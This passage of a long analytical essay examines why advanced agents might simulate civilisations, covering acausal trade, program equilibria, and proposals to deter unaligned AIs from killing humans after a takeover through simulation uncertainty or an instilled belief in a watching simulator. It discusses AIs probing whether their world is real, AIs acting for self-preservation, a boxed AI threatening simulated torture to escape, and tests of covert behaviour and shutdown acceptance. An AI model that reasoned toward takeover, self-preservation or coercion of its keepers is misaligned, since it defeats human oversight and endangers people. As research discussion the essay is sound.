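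In an infinite universe, N is infinite and the sum no longer gives an answer. The forum post *Request for input on multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR)* raises this doubt. The argument seems to require a multiverse with many well-correlated agents but not infinitely many, and the poster thought it most likely that there is either no multiverse or an infinite one.

The gain also depends on identifying others' values correctly. If a share e of all the help goes to goals that nobody has, the 2 in the formula becomes 2 − 3e, so trade stops being worthwhile when two-thirds of the help is wasted. Better research lowers e, but the paperclip maximiser's own research improves only what it makes for others, so it benefits only if their diligence correlates with its own. Devoting resources to simulations is therefore part of the cooperation, and a causal decision theorist in this position would devote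 none.

Oesterheld argued that humans can already get at least weak evidence about distant values. His practical advice, which requires little detail about those values, is to promote ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and to make sure that our descendants, who will be better at this, take part. A superintelligence could learn more by simulating a sample of civilisations and counting the goals of the superintelligences they produce. It wouldn't need an enormous sample, because a goal that one superintelligence in a million holds should get only about a millionth of the help, which hardly justifies the 100 million runs needed to measure how common it is.

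Civilisations in other universes are harder to simulate than those in neighbouring galaxies. A superintelligence can never check which physical laws hold in a universe it can't observe, or how often those laws lead to life, so it has to work out both from theory before simulating anything.

Simulating civilisations is also a poor way to measure correlation, because the finished superintelligence makes the relevant decision, not the species that built it. The simulator has to either run the superintelligence as well or find a theory of how such agents decide. If such agents all arrive at the same decision theory, r could be fairly large. But two agents can both accept superrationality and have so little else in common that one's choice is almost no evidence about the other's.

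One formal result suggests that a rough measure of likeness might be enough. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-player ore example. Each player can either defect, taking 1 for itself, or cooperate, giving 3 to the other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference between the players is no higher than that threshold. In one example, the measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20 per cent of the time, but the other then defects 10 per cent of the time. The first player gains 0.2 and loses 0.3 on average, so it does better to keep its threshold at 1. The paper proves that observing this one number allows all the cooperative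 outcomes that full knowledge of each other would. However, someone has to give both players the measurement, and superintelligences in separate universes have nobody to take it.

### Norms instead of partners

Andrew Critch, who has proved several theorems about agents that can read each other's code, thinks it is a mistake to picture distant agents making deals through nested simulations of one another, since arguments and proofs avoid that regress and take less computation. He also thinks that, instead of making one-on-one deals, an agent would do better to work out what distant civilisations broadly approve of and do that, because many of them will then reward it at once. Each civilisation also has some influence over what the others come to tolerate, so it can refuse trades that it wants to discourage.

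He illustrates how reasoning can avoid the regress with a short theorem known as Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that all the agents follow some norm, and let □x mean that there is a proof of x. Suppose the agents will all follow the norm if they can prove that □x → x, in other words that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. Then:

1. If x is true, □x → x is true as well.
2. So anyone with a proof of x can get a proof of □x → x. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
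3. By the agents' policy, □(□x → x) → x.
4. From steps 2 and 3, □x → x.
5. Step 4 is now proved, so □(□x → x).
6. From steps 3 and 5, x.

The derivation concludes that everyone follows the norm without simulating anyone, but step 3 assumes that the agents' policy is already known, and the original problem was to find out what policies distant agents have. The derivation also works for any x, good or bad. Oesterheld made a similar point about proof-based programs for the prisoner's dilemma in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two programs that each cooperate if they can prove that the other cooperates will both cooperate, and by the same reasoning, two programs that each defect if they can prove that the other defects will both defect.

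Critch proposes that norms of respecting boundaries would win. Cells have membranes, families have fences and countries have borders, so any civilisation that thinks about norms will probably notice boundaries and expect others to notice them. On a cosmic scale, the norm might be that aliens should get our consent before visiting us or filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. He believes moral philosophers have long reasoned in roughly this way. He doesn't expect AI systems to discover such norms and obey them automatically.

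One reader replied that Critch had shown only that simulation isn't the main method. Every method has diminishing returns, the reader argued, so a superintelligence would probably use some of each. It also wouldn't need to nest its simulations, because it could fill in the results of the inner ones from other simulations. Another reader called proof search intractable and doubted that the results extend far beyond toy games. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer raise a related worry in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If the other agent is something like a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what it will do, but one can still run it.

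The same reader who doubted the proofs also pointed out that norms may depend on facts we don't know. If most civilisations for some reason hated logarithmic spirals, there would be a norm against them, and we could think about boundaries for ever without discovering it. Of the replies, this seems to me the most useful for judging whether civilisations get simulated. Critch is probably right that agents wouldn't negotiate through towers of nested simulations. But his alternative requires them to know what the population of distant agents generally approves of, and if they can't work that out from theory, they might learn it by surveying simulated civilisations.

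Bostrom (2024) describes a similar order among powerful agents in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, an unfinished draft. He uses "cosmic host" for the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be superintelligences, galactic civilisations, simulators or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because there are so many ways it could exist. Its members might share norms because advanced societies converge on the same values, or even because failed attempts to align AI tend to go wrong in the same direction. They could also coordinate by modelling one another's choices, as in acausal trade.

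Host members may also have reason to model weaker civilisations that have nothing to trade. In one of Bostrom's cases, host member A wants someone in a region it can't reach to behave in a certain way, because host member B is modelling that person and will treat A's interests differently depending on the result. Bostrom lists running vast numbers of human-like histories among the host's probable abilities, though he doesn't claim that B needs a full simulation to model the person.

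His draft also shows that a general argument for cooperation doesn't settle what cosmic norms require. They might give one vote to each person, to each civilisation or to each joule of energy, or extra votes to whoever came earlier. A superintelligence that wanted to comply would have to know which rule applied. Bostrom expects that the host would care less about a newcomer's exact goals than about how cooperative it is, which may depend on its decision theory and on how easily its goals can be satisfied. Most humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, which makes us easy to bargain with, whereas a paperclip maximiser that values every paperclip equally would be indifferent between the two options.

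### Paying to simulate another player

Game theorists have studied much simpler agents that can simulate each other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI money manager from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, her money earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she walks away and neither side gains anything.

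Now Bobble shares some of the AI's code, and for $7,000 Alice can have a programmer simulate the AI and see which it does. If she always paid, Bobble would always cooperate. But then she would be wasting $7,000, and if she stopped paying, Bobble would cheat. The stable outcome is a mixture. Let d be the chance that the AI defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice gets on average

25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts it blindly, and

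25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates it first.

Alice does equally well by trusting Bobble blindly or simulating it when d, the chance that Bobble defects, is 7 per cent. Bobble gets $25,000 if it cooperates. If it defects, it gets $150,000 when Alice trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates it. Bobble therefore does equally well by cooperating or defecting when Alice trusts it blindly one time in six and simulates it the other five. At these rates, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

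The same equations give the outcome for other prices:

| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 83% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 83% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 83% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| $25,000 | no trade | never | $0 | $0 |

Trade ends once a simulation costs $20,000, a fifth of what Alice has at risk. Below that, a lower price makes Bobble cheat less but doesn't make Alice simulate more often, so we can't assume that superintelligences with cheaper computing would run more simulations of one another. The option to simulate also doesn't guarantee a deal. If a simulation costs $7,000 and Alice thinks Bobble will defect at least 72 per cent of the time, she'll neither simulate Bobble nor trade, and Bobble has no reason to change.

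Kovařík and colleagues proved that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to a better outcome for both players, simulation that takes few resources makes that outcome possible. In other games, simulation can do harm. For example, two people might consider a business in which the first would keep their share of the money in an account with a secret password. If the second can simulate the first choosing the password, the second can steal the money, so the first won't agree to the business. A superintelligence with weapons or secrets has the same reason to avoid being easy to simulate.

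Simulation can also leave the simulator worse off. In one of their games, the simulator gets a payoff of 2 and the other player gets 1 when nobody can simulate. When simulation is free, there is a second stable outcome in which the other player commits to a different action, knowing that the simulator will see it and choose the best response. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2. An agent that expects its partners to simulate it could similarly commit to demanding terms, which might leave those partners worse off than if they couldn't simulate it.

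### Players who simulate each other

In the Bobble game, only Alice simulates. If both players' programs simulated each other and copied the result, neither would ever finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one happens to cooperate without simulating. The program running that simulation then copies the move and cooperates, as does each program above it, up to the real players.

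With ε at 1 per cent, the chain contains 99 simulations on average, but a larger ε makes it much shorter. In the game where each player takes 1 or gives the other 3, a player who always cooperates with this program gets 3, and one who always defects gets 1 + 3ε on average, so cooperating is better whenever ε is less than two-thirds. With ε at one half, the chain averages a single simulation, though the program then gives 3 half the time even to a player who always defects. So between two players, the regress that Critch objects to need not use much computation, at least in a game this simple.

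With more than two players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* explains that a program with n opponents to simulate starts n(1 − ε) further calls on average. With two opponents and ε at 1 per cent, each layer is 1.98 times as large as the one before, and the twentieth has about 860,000 calls. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this growth. But according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld's approach doesn't generally work for three or more players, and even with two players it can sustain only a limited range of deals. Acausal trade across a multiverse would have far more than three participants.

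Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagined a device that shows two agents the same simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma before they play for real. This doesn't help them cooperate if the simulated agents have no such device, because anyone who has watched a simulation then knows that they are real and that nobody will watch them in turn, so they defect. The device has to show the simulated agents a simulation too, with some chance each time that it won't run another level, so that nobody can tell whether they are real.

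Let p be the chance that the device runs another level, and suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. Real agents who do this get 3 each. An agent who considers defecting is real with probability 1 − p, and then defecting gets it 4, made up of 3 from the other player and 1 from itself. With probability p it is simulated, somebody outside the simulation sees it defect, and the real agents end up with 1 each. On average, defecting gives 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, which is less than 3 when p is more than one-third. If p is 99 per cent, defecting gives only 1.03.

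The calculation is the same as for a repeated game with a chance p of another round each time, and Kovařík and colleagues proved that the two situations are strategically equivalent in general. Unlike superrationality, the argument doesn't rely on a controversial decision theory. An agent cooperates because it might be in a simulation and the real players might see what it does. Simulation therefore has an advantage over proof when trading with a causal decision theorist, who could ignore a proof about its behaviour but not the possibility that it is the simulated copy.

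The equivalence also means that simulation shares a weakness of repeated games, which have a great many stable outcomes. One player could insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of levels is a multiple of ten, and threaten to defect for good if the other refuses. Simulation makes a deal possible, but the players still have to agree on which deal to make and on using the device. In the paper's practical example, two donors give their programs to a trusted third party, who runs them and makes the donations. Distant superintelligences have no third party, and two agents running separate simulations may see different things.

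### From players to civilisations

All these results concern agents that choose between a few actions and whose code somebody has supplied, not the civilisations that produce agents. Bobble gave Alice part of its code, but a distant superintelligence gives the simulator nothing, so the simulator has to reconstruct it by guessing at the history of the civilisation it came from. If the guess is wrong in some detail that matters, the simulator will bargain with a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Alice would notice if she lost money, but a superintelligence trading with another universe would never discover its mistake.

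Players who supply code may supply false code or change it later, as Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge. A commenter under *A note on the compatibility of different robust program equilibria* predicted that cooperation would easily collapse into defection if one side had more computing power or could sometimes fake its code. Nobody is deliberately feeding false histories to a simulator in another universe, but unequal computing power seems likely. An older superintelligence may be able to simulate a younger one that can't simulate it back.

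The players must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovařík and colleagues are confident of this for a program that reads a list of numbers and outputs a donation, but they expect it to get much harder to achieve as agents interact more with the world. If the donors' programs had access to real bank accounts, the third party would have to build a convincing copy of the bank. To fool a superintelligence, the simulator might have to fake everything the superintelligence's instruments can observe. The researchers also note that their agents know how the whole arrangement works and are unsure only of their place in it, whereas we would have to revise our picture of the world if we learned that we were simulated.

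Humans also have very little that a distant superintelligence could want. Until someone here builds a superintelligence, nobody on Earth can convert a galaxy into whatever a trading partner values, or predict an alien mind well enough to reciprocate. A simulator interested only in trade would therefore run our history to learn what superintelligence we are about to build and how it would bargain. It could simulate us at whatever fidelity gives a reliable answer, and our opinions about the deal would matter only to the extent that they affect what we build.

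## Simulating civilisations to influence the AIs they build

In the joint simulation that Kovařík and colleagues imagined, an agent cooperates because it might be the simulated copy. A simulator could use the same doubt to influence AIs in places it will never reach. Suppose it runs many simulations of civilisations that are about to build a powerful AI, and rewards each AI that treats its makers well. A newly built AI in base reality can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it also has a reason to treat its makers well, even though nobody in base reality will reward it.

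### From Nelson to anthropic capture

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 on SL4, an early internet forum about superintelligence. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) describes Nelson's version as one in which humans reward the AI directly for sharing with them. Bostrom discussed the idea briefly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it anthropic capture. The idea depends on what the AI believes, so an AI that thinks the simulators might exist could hold back even if they don't.

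*The Hour I First Believed* recounts a version by Stuart Armstrong in which the AI is the simulator and a human is the target. An AI locked in a box tells its keeper that five minutes ago it made a million conscious copies of him, that all of them are hearing this message, and that it will torture the copies unless he lets it out. If the AI is telling the truth, the keeper has about a one in a million chance of being the original. Matolcsi reverses the roles so that humans influence the AI, and he proposes rewards instead of threats.

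### What the AI has to do, and when

Matolcsi's proposal starts with the possible futures that go well, in which humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values. Humanity then spreads across much of the universe and spends a small part of its resources simulating societies on the verge of building AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just smart enough to take over its world but hasn't yet built much larger successors. Matolcsi expects such an advanced civilisation to manage this, especially since it can interfere with the AI's sensors and even its thinking. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, the civilisation could let life evolve on real planets, under a sky of fake stars, and watch through tiny robots.

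When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch it. To earn the reward, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must then change its code so that it will never harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to keep them from wiping themselves out. This may be difficult, because the AI has to control its successors' goals, the problem its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs.

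The AI has to commit before it becomes much smarter or learns much more about the world. Otherwise it could wait until it knew whether it was in a simulation and spare the humans only if it was, and the humans in base reality would get nothing. So the simulators withhold the reward from any AI that starts testing whether its world is real before committing, for instance by colonising space on a scale that would take a lot of computing power to fake. Once it has committed, an AI can expand as much as it likes. As its territory grows, it will become more confident that nobody is simulating it, but by then it can't go back on its commitment.

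An AI that passes gets 10 planets in the real universe, which it can use as it likes so long as it doesn't torture sentient beings. One that fails gets at best a server to run on.

### When the bargain pays

Suppose a paperclip maximiser is sure that it is either in base reality or in one of these simulations, and let p be the probability it gives to being in a simulation. Sparing the humans costs it 1 planet in base reality and gains it 10 in a simulation, so on average it gains

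10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1.

This is positive when p is more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A smaller reward requires a higher probability. Matolcsi would give the AI only 2 planets if it killed most people but permanently left some alive and free. To spare even those people for that reward, the AI would have to believe the probability that it was in a simulation was more than 1/3.

How large p is depends on how many simulations there are. Let s be the share of civilisations like ours that succeed in building an AI with their own values, and n the number of simulations that each of them runs. In the remaining civilisations, an AI takes over. If an AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the AIs in its situation, real or simulated, then

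p = sn / (sn + 1 − s).

If half of all civilisations succeed and each runs two simulations, p is two-thirds. If only one in a thousand succeeds, each has to run 100 simulations to get p above 1/11, and also has to give away 1,000 planets.

More generally, if sparing the humans costs c and each simulated AI gets R, the AI should cooperate when

snR > (1 − s)c.

The left side is what the successful civilisations hand over and the right side is what the real AIs give up, both averaged over all civilisations. So the bargain works only if the successful civilisations fully compensate for what AIs give up in the failed ones. Matolcsi accepts this and admits that, despite his title, he isn't tricking the AI. He says people who want to maximise total happiness should reject the bargain, because it uses up more planets than it saves. He would accept it anyway, because he doesn't want an AI to kill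 his friends and their children.

The AI might give up much more than one planet by sparing the Earth, because stripping it for its first factories could let the AI start expanding sooner. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts 3 galaxies out of reach, about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding towards us, a year's delay might lose the AI as much as one part in 100 million. Ten planets are negligible by comparison, so the simulators would have to find out how much each AI expects to lose and give it significantly more. To keep the break-even probability at 1/11 in the worse case, they would have to give each AI one ten-millionth of everything they own. Matolcsi thinks enough people care about their families to give that much.

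The bargain does less to prevent deaths during the takeover. Matolcsi would deduct planets in proportion to the number of people the AI kills, but an AI in base reality would lose the whole universe if it lost the race to a rival. He expects it wouldn't destroy Papua New Guinea for no reason, but might well destroy the United States if that helped it win.

### AIs that only want to survive

Matolcsi thinks humans could ask for more from an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that shares human values and has instructions to protect the old one. If it kept power but spared the humans, he would give it a 50 per cent chance of survival, falling to at most 25 per cent if it harmed them unnecessarily.

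Suppose such an AI is certain to survive in base reality if it keeps power, and 90 per cent likely to survive there if it hands power over. Handing power over raises its chance of survival by 50 percentage points in a simulation and lowers it by 10 in base reality. It should therefore hand power over if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is greater than one in six.

But an AI that gives away a universe so easily will attract other offers. It might also take over the universe, simulate its own early life many times, and grant all the copies eternal life, which would make it confident of surviving without human help. Matolcsi doesn't know how to reason about this strategy.

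An AI that only wants to survive is also the best target for a simulator that is itself a paperclip maximiser. Such a simulator values paperclips equally wherever they are, so it won't give up 10 planets to save 1. It could gain from trading with a young AI with ambitions like its own only if they value the same resources differently, as with the ore for paperclips and thumbtacks. But it might persuade the AI that only wants survival to turn its whole region into paperclips in exchange for a server. Humans who care about particular people can be more generous, because having slightly fewer planets hardly affects them.

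### Whether enough civilisations succeed

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who had argued against weaker versions of the idea, doubts that the successes would have enough resources to make up for the failures. He reasons using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. The problem may be so hard that humanity fails in nearly all branches, or so easy that it succeeds in nearly all, and we don't know which. So even if we think humanity has a 20 per cent chance of success, it doesn't follow that it succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches.

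If success from here would take 75 even-odds quantum coincidences, about 3 in 10^23 branches (2^−75) would survive. *Karma Tests* puts the number of stars within reach at 10^22, so even if the survivors handed over everything they had, they could offer only about a quarter of a star for each branch that failed.

Matolcsi replied that he doesn't believe the share is that low, and that he sees no reason to count only the branches that split from ours recently. Humans whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago could contribute too. Soares answered that they would also have far more lost populations to save. That is true, but the formula depends only on the ratio of successes to failures, which needn't get worse as we include more distant branches. Whether distant survivors would care about us may matter more.

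They then argued about how much difference a few quantum events can make. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences could change a lot over 50 years, because chance events affect which people are born. He was much less sure that they could save us if they all had to happen in the next few years. Another commenter used Soares as an example. If his existence lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one in 10 billion, and he was born because of a single quantum coincidence, then that coincidence alone makes a difference about 4 trillion times as large as 2^−75. The commenter admitted that this argument is rough, since it averages over things we don't know, such as whether the problem is solvable.

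Even one success in 10 billion would be too few if sparing humans delays each AI by a year. With Ord's estimate of what a year costs, the survivors would have to pay at least this much:

| Share of branches in which humans succeed | Minimum payment, as a share of what the survivors own |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 20% |
| 1 in 10 billion | twice everything they own |
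| 3 in 10^23 | about 7.5 trillion times everything they own |

The proposal doesn't need good odds of success, but it probably fails if they are worse than about one in a billion. Nobody can measure the share, and the estimates in this dispute differ by far more than a factor of a billion.

### Whom to pay, and whether anyone would

Soares also pointed out that not every AI that takes over will want paperclips. Humans might survive in 1 per cent of branches while AIs make paperclips in another 1 per cent, giant gold obelisks in another, and so on. The survivors would struggle to work out which AI killed the humans in other branches, and would have to divide the resources they offered among all the possible AIs.

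Matolcsi replied that the simulators can look at what each simulated AI wants and reward it with that. Dividing the rewards among AIs with different goals doesn't make the bargain worse if the simulators run each kind of AI as often as it really occurs. Suppose a hundred goals are equally common. Each goal then gets a hundredth of the rewards, but the real AIs with that goal also give up only a hundredth of what all the real AIs give up, so the bargain is as good for each of them as if they all wanted the same thing.

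The survivors might prefer to spend their resources on something else. Soares guessed that one large universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so survivors would do better to keep what they have. Matolcsi answered that many people would clearly give up a few planets to save a world like their own, and could do so using their own share of resources even if most of their neighbours disagreed. He added that if people who warn that AI will probably kill our children wouldn't commit a billionth of humanity's future resources to making that less likely, they should say so openly.

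Matolcsi also wanted to commit himself now, since he expected to feel less strongly about it after surviving for a million years. A commenter objected that such a promise is only one person shouting at another, like a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of it on action figures. Another commenter pointed out that a young AI can't know whether the humans will keep their word. If it thinks the chance is one in two, the humans who do keep their word have to give it twice as much, which they can spare if successes are common.

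### Rival simulators

Soares saw no particular reason why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans. Matolcsi replied that an AI would ask who might want to simulate Earth at this moment, and that humans' descendants would be an obvious answer. But another answer is Miller and Turchin's paperclip maximiser, which would simulate the same moment to find out what we build and wouldn't reward anyone.

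Simulators who give no reward don't affect the bargain much. If a paperclip maximiser is in one of their simulations, nothing it does there changes how many real paperclips exist, so it can ignore that possibility. It should spare the humans as long as a simulation that rewards kindness is more than a tenth as likely as base reality. Only simulators who reward killing humans would weaken its reason to spare them. If these were as common as simulators who reward sparing humans, and both offered 10 planets, the rewards would cancel out.

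A commenter suggested that AIs that had taken over would run simulations of their own, in which young AIs that ignored the humans did well. If AIs usually win, they would have far more resources for this than humans would. Matolcsi replied that most of the resources go to the rewards rather than the simulations, and that an AI that values every planet equally won't offer more than humans who would give up many planets to save one. A paperclip maximiser also wouldn't gain anything by rewarding its own copies with paperclips, because it would have made those paperclips anyway.

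Soares thinks there are more likely buyers nearby. An AI might save copies of human minds and sell them to aliens it meets at the edge of its territory. Some of the aliens might give us a pleasant life, but others might have stranger reasons for wanting us. If Soares is right, an AI could have a reason to preserve us without any simulated civilisations or promises from distant humans.

### Whether anyone needs to run the simulations

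In the formula, the number of simulations and the reward for each appear only as a product. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should respond the same way to a million simulations that each give it 10 planets as to a single one that gives it 10 million. If it follows logical decision theory, the survivors may not have to simulate it, as long as they can predict what it would do and reward it accordingly. Soares therefore thought the simulations contributed nothing to the proposal. Another commenter called them "mostly a distraction" from a plausible acausal trade.

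Matolcsi agrees that this is true of ideal agents, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will be one. It might follow causal decision theory, as he thinks many humans do, in which case only the chance of being in a simulation would sway it. It may also dismiss a tiny chance of an enormous reward, so the simulators would do better to run a million simulations with modest rewards, which would add little to the total resources needed. He also thinks it about 50 per cent likely that the survivors would need some kind of simulation just to predict what AIs want and which of them would spare humans.

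Relying on prediction is also a problem because the AI makes its biggest concessions during and just after its takeover, when it may still be bad at predicting what anyone far away will do. If the humans know that it can't predict them, they have less reason to reward it, and it has less reason to expect a reward. Simulation requires less of the AI, which only has to realise that it might be in one.

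So this motive leads to simulated civilisations mainly if young AIs are imperfectly rational or hard to predict. Otherwise, the successful civilisations may give the rewards without simulating anybody.

### Tests of how the strong treat the weak

*Karma Tests* proposes simulating agents that believe they are the most powerful beings in existence and rewarding those that are kind to weaker ones. The simulators would edit the agents' minds so that mathematics and logic seemed to prove that nobody could challenge them. In one example, the rulers of a fantasy world are old women who have mastered magic. When they try to work out why magic exists, the simulators adjust their reasoning so that its existence seems inevitable. If they decide to torture people, the simulators secretly replace the victims with actors. After a few years, the simulators reveal themselves and give the merciful rulers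 a share of the real world's resources.

The scheme is meant to cover the case in which humans lose to AI in practically every branch, leaving nobody to reward the AI. Even if a superintelligence had proved that humans always lose, it couldn't be sure that its simulators hadn't tampered with the proof. *Karma Tests* suggests that this remote possibility might persuade it to set aside 0.0000001 per cent of the universe for weaker beings. With 10^22 stars within reach, that would be 10 trillion stars.

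Matolcsi objected that an AI in such deep doubt couldn't know whether its simulators cared about humans, octopuses or rocks. The author answered that the universe has room for every weaker agent, so the AI could be kind to them all. Matolcsi replied that an AI that can't trust its own logic can't be sure what counts as an agent, or why it should help only those that already exist, and that there isn't room for everything that might qualify. He would rather start with deals between branches that separated when the race to build AI began, where each side can guess what the others want, and extend the deals to stranger worlds later.

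### Influencing a predictor through its explanations

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that simulators could influence an ideal predictor simply by being among the explanations it considers. This predictor, the one inside AIXI, uses the universal prior, which gives shorter programs more weight.

Some short programs describe whole universes, and civilisations may evolve in some of those. One such civilisation might realise that somebody elsewhere makes important decisions using a predictor based on the universal prior. It could reproduce the predictor's data at an easily described place in its own universe, and at a crucial moment continue the data in whatever way suits its goals. A program that describes the civilisation's universe and reads the data from that place fits all the predictor's data so far. If this program is 20 bits shorter than the one that describes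 the data's true source, it gets about a million times as much weight, and the predictor makes the forecast the civilisation wants.

Christiano thinks an explanation that involves a simulating civilisation might be shorter than the honest one, because the civilisation can choose a place that takes few bits to describe, whereas the honest explanation has to locate the real data wherever it happens to be. A commenter under Matolcsi's post argued that explaining an AI's observations as a simulation takes a longer program, because the program has to describe a universe and then also find a particular simulation inside it. Matolcsi answered that picking out a server on some planet takes no more bits than picking out the real Earth. Nobody has worked out the lengths of these programs. Christiano's argument applies to a real AI only if the AI's approximation of the universal prior still takes such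 civilisations into account.

### Training an AI to believe in a simulator

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes giving an AI the belief that it is in a simulation, without running any simulations. In this belief, which he calls Simulation Theology, our world is a training run for humans, whereas in Matolcsi's simulations the simulators are testing the AI. An optimiser in base reality sees everything the AI does. If the AI harms humans, it spoils their training, and the optimiser may intervene or end the run, and the AI with it. Habdank admits that neither robotics nor optimisation theory requires humans to be at the centre. He put them there so that harming them would be against the AI's interests.

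Let p be the AI's credence in this story, q the chance that a harmful plan would trigger an intervention or end the run, L how much the AI values the run continuing, and G what it expects to gain from the plan. The threat deters the AI when pqL > G. If q is 10 per cent, L has to be more than a thousand times G when p is 1 per cent, and more than 10 million times G when p is one in a million. Habdank wants developers to tell the AI that they constructed the story and that nobody knows whether its main premise is true. This is more honest than presenting it as fact, but it may lower p. Matolcsi similarly worries that an AI might not act on his own proposal, since some people who are very shrewd in practical politics would never act on an argument about simulations.

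Habdank has not tested the idea and reports no results. He proposes an experiment that compares nine versions of the same model. One gets no further training, and the other eight get equal amounts, on different material:

- ordinary safety training
- an all-seeing observer who does nothing
- a threat of shutdown or punishment, without an all-seeing observer
- a link between the AI's survival and human welfare, with no simulation
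- a plain statement that human flourishing matters
- the full Simulation Theology
- an equally elaborate cosmology that has nothing to do with AI safety
- the rules that follow from Simulation Theology, without the story

The researchers would measure how much each version's behaviour changes when it thinks nobody is watching, how often it acts covertly, and whether it accepts being shut down. Habdank predicts that the full story will do best, but says developers should use the plain rules if they work equally well. The researchers could try a simpler version at once by putting each text in the instructions a model reads before a conversation, though the model might then only act as if it believed the text. The experiment would show whether a belief about simulators can change a model's behaviour, which Matolcsi's proposal also assumes.

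### Which AIs to simulate

Anyone who runs the simulations has to decide which AIs to put in them, and Soares thinks the survivors would choose badly. He compares their task to reconstructing the state of a gas that was once compressed into the corner of a container and has since spread out. It's easy to come up with a plausible arrangement of the particles, but almost none of those arrangements would return to the corner if time ran in reverse. Similarly, the survivors can imagine many plausible AIs, but physics produces only some of them. If their guesses contain N bits more uncertainty than the real distribution, only about one in 2^N of the AIs they simulate will match a real one, which is about one in a trillion when N is 40.

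Matolcsi replied that they don't have to match, because a young AI knows no more than the simulators about which AIs are real. It can see how strong gravity is and who built it, but these details would have surprised it equally in a simulation and in base reality. So if there are two simulated takeovers for every real one, the AI should still think there is a two-thirds chance that it is in a simulation. Neither convinced the other, and each was willing to bet $100 that a panel of judges would agree with him.

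Matolcsi's reply works for details whose real frequency the AI can't estimate, but it might be able to estimate some. Suppose paperclip maximisers carry out one in 10 real takeovers but only one in 100 simulated ones, because the simulators have underestimated how common these AIs are. A paperclip maximiser that knows this should divide its odds of being in a simulation by 10. The odds fall from 2:1 to 1:5, a probability of about 17 per cent, which is still high enough for it to spare the humans in exchange for 10 planets. If paperclip maximisers carry out only one in 1,000 simulated takeovers, the probability is about 2 per cent, and it should refuse the deal.

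The simulators therefore need to know what kinds of AI are built by civilisations like ours, how often each kind takes over, and what it wants, at least as well as a young AI knows these things. Matolcsi thinks they could easily learn this by simulating how such AIs come about. Miller and Turchin's paperclip maximiser carries out much the same survey to learn about its neighbours. The simulators would have to do theirs before they could offer any AI a convincing reward.

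## Cost, danger and moral objections, and ways to study without simulating

A simulator uses computing power that it could use for something else, whether it studies young AIs to reward them or to defend itself against them. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) argued that an advanced civilisation would need only a tiny share of its computing power. Bostrom estimated that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. The lower figure is scaled up from a piece of the retina that engineers had already reproduced in silicon, and the upper one is based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. He estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations.

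A rough check gives a figure about ten times higher than Bostrom's. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 30 years, they have lived about 10^20 seconds in total. Simulating that at Bostrom's rates takes 10^34 to 10^37 operations. He wrote that an error of several orders of magnitude wouldn't affect his argument, because a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations a second. The 3 million runs needed to find a one-in-a-million kind of superintelligence would take that computer 3 seconds at 10^36 operations per run, or 30 seconds at 10^37.

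These seconds measure the amount of computation, not how long a run takes. Each moment of a history depends on the one before, so the computer can't finish a single run at once by dividing it among all its processors, though it can do many runs side by side. If simulated brains work a million times faster than real ones, a century takes 53 minutes, and 200,000 years of human history take about ten weeks.

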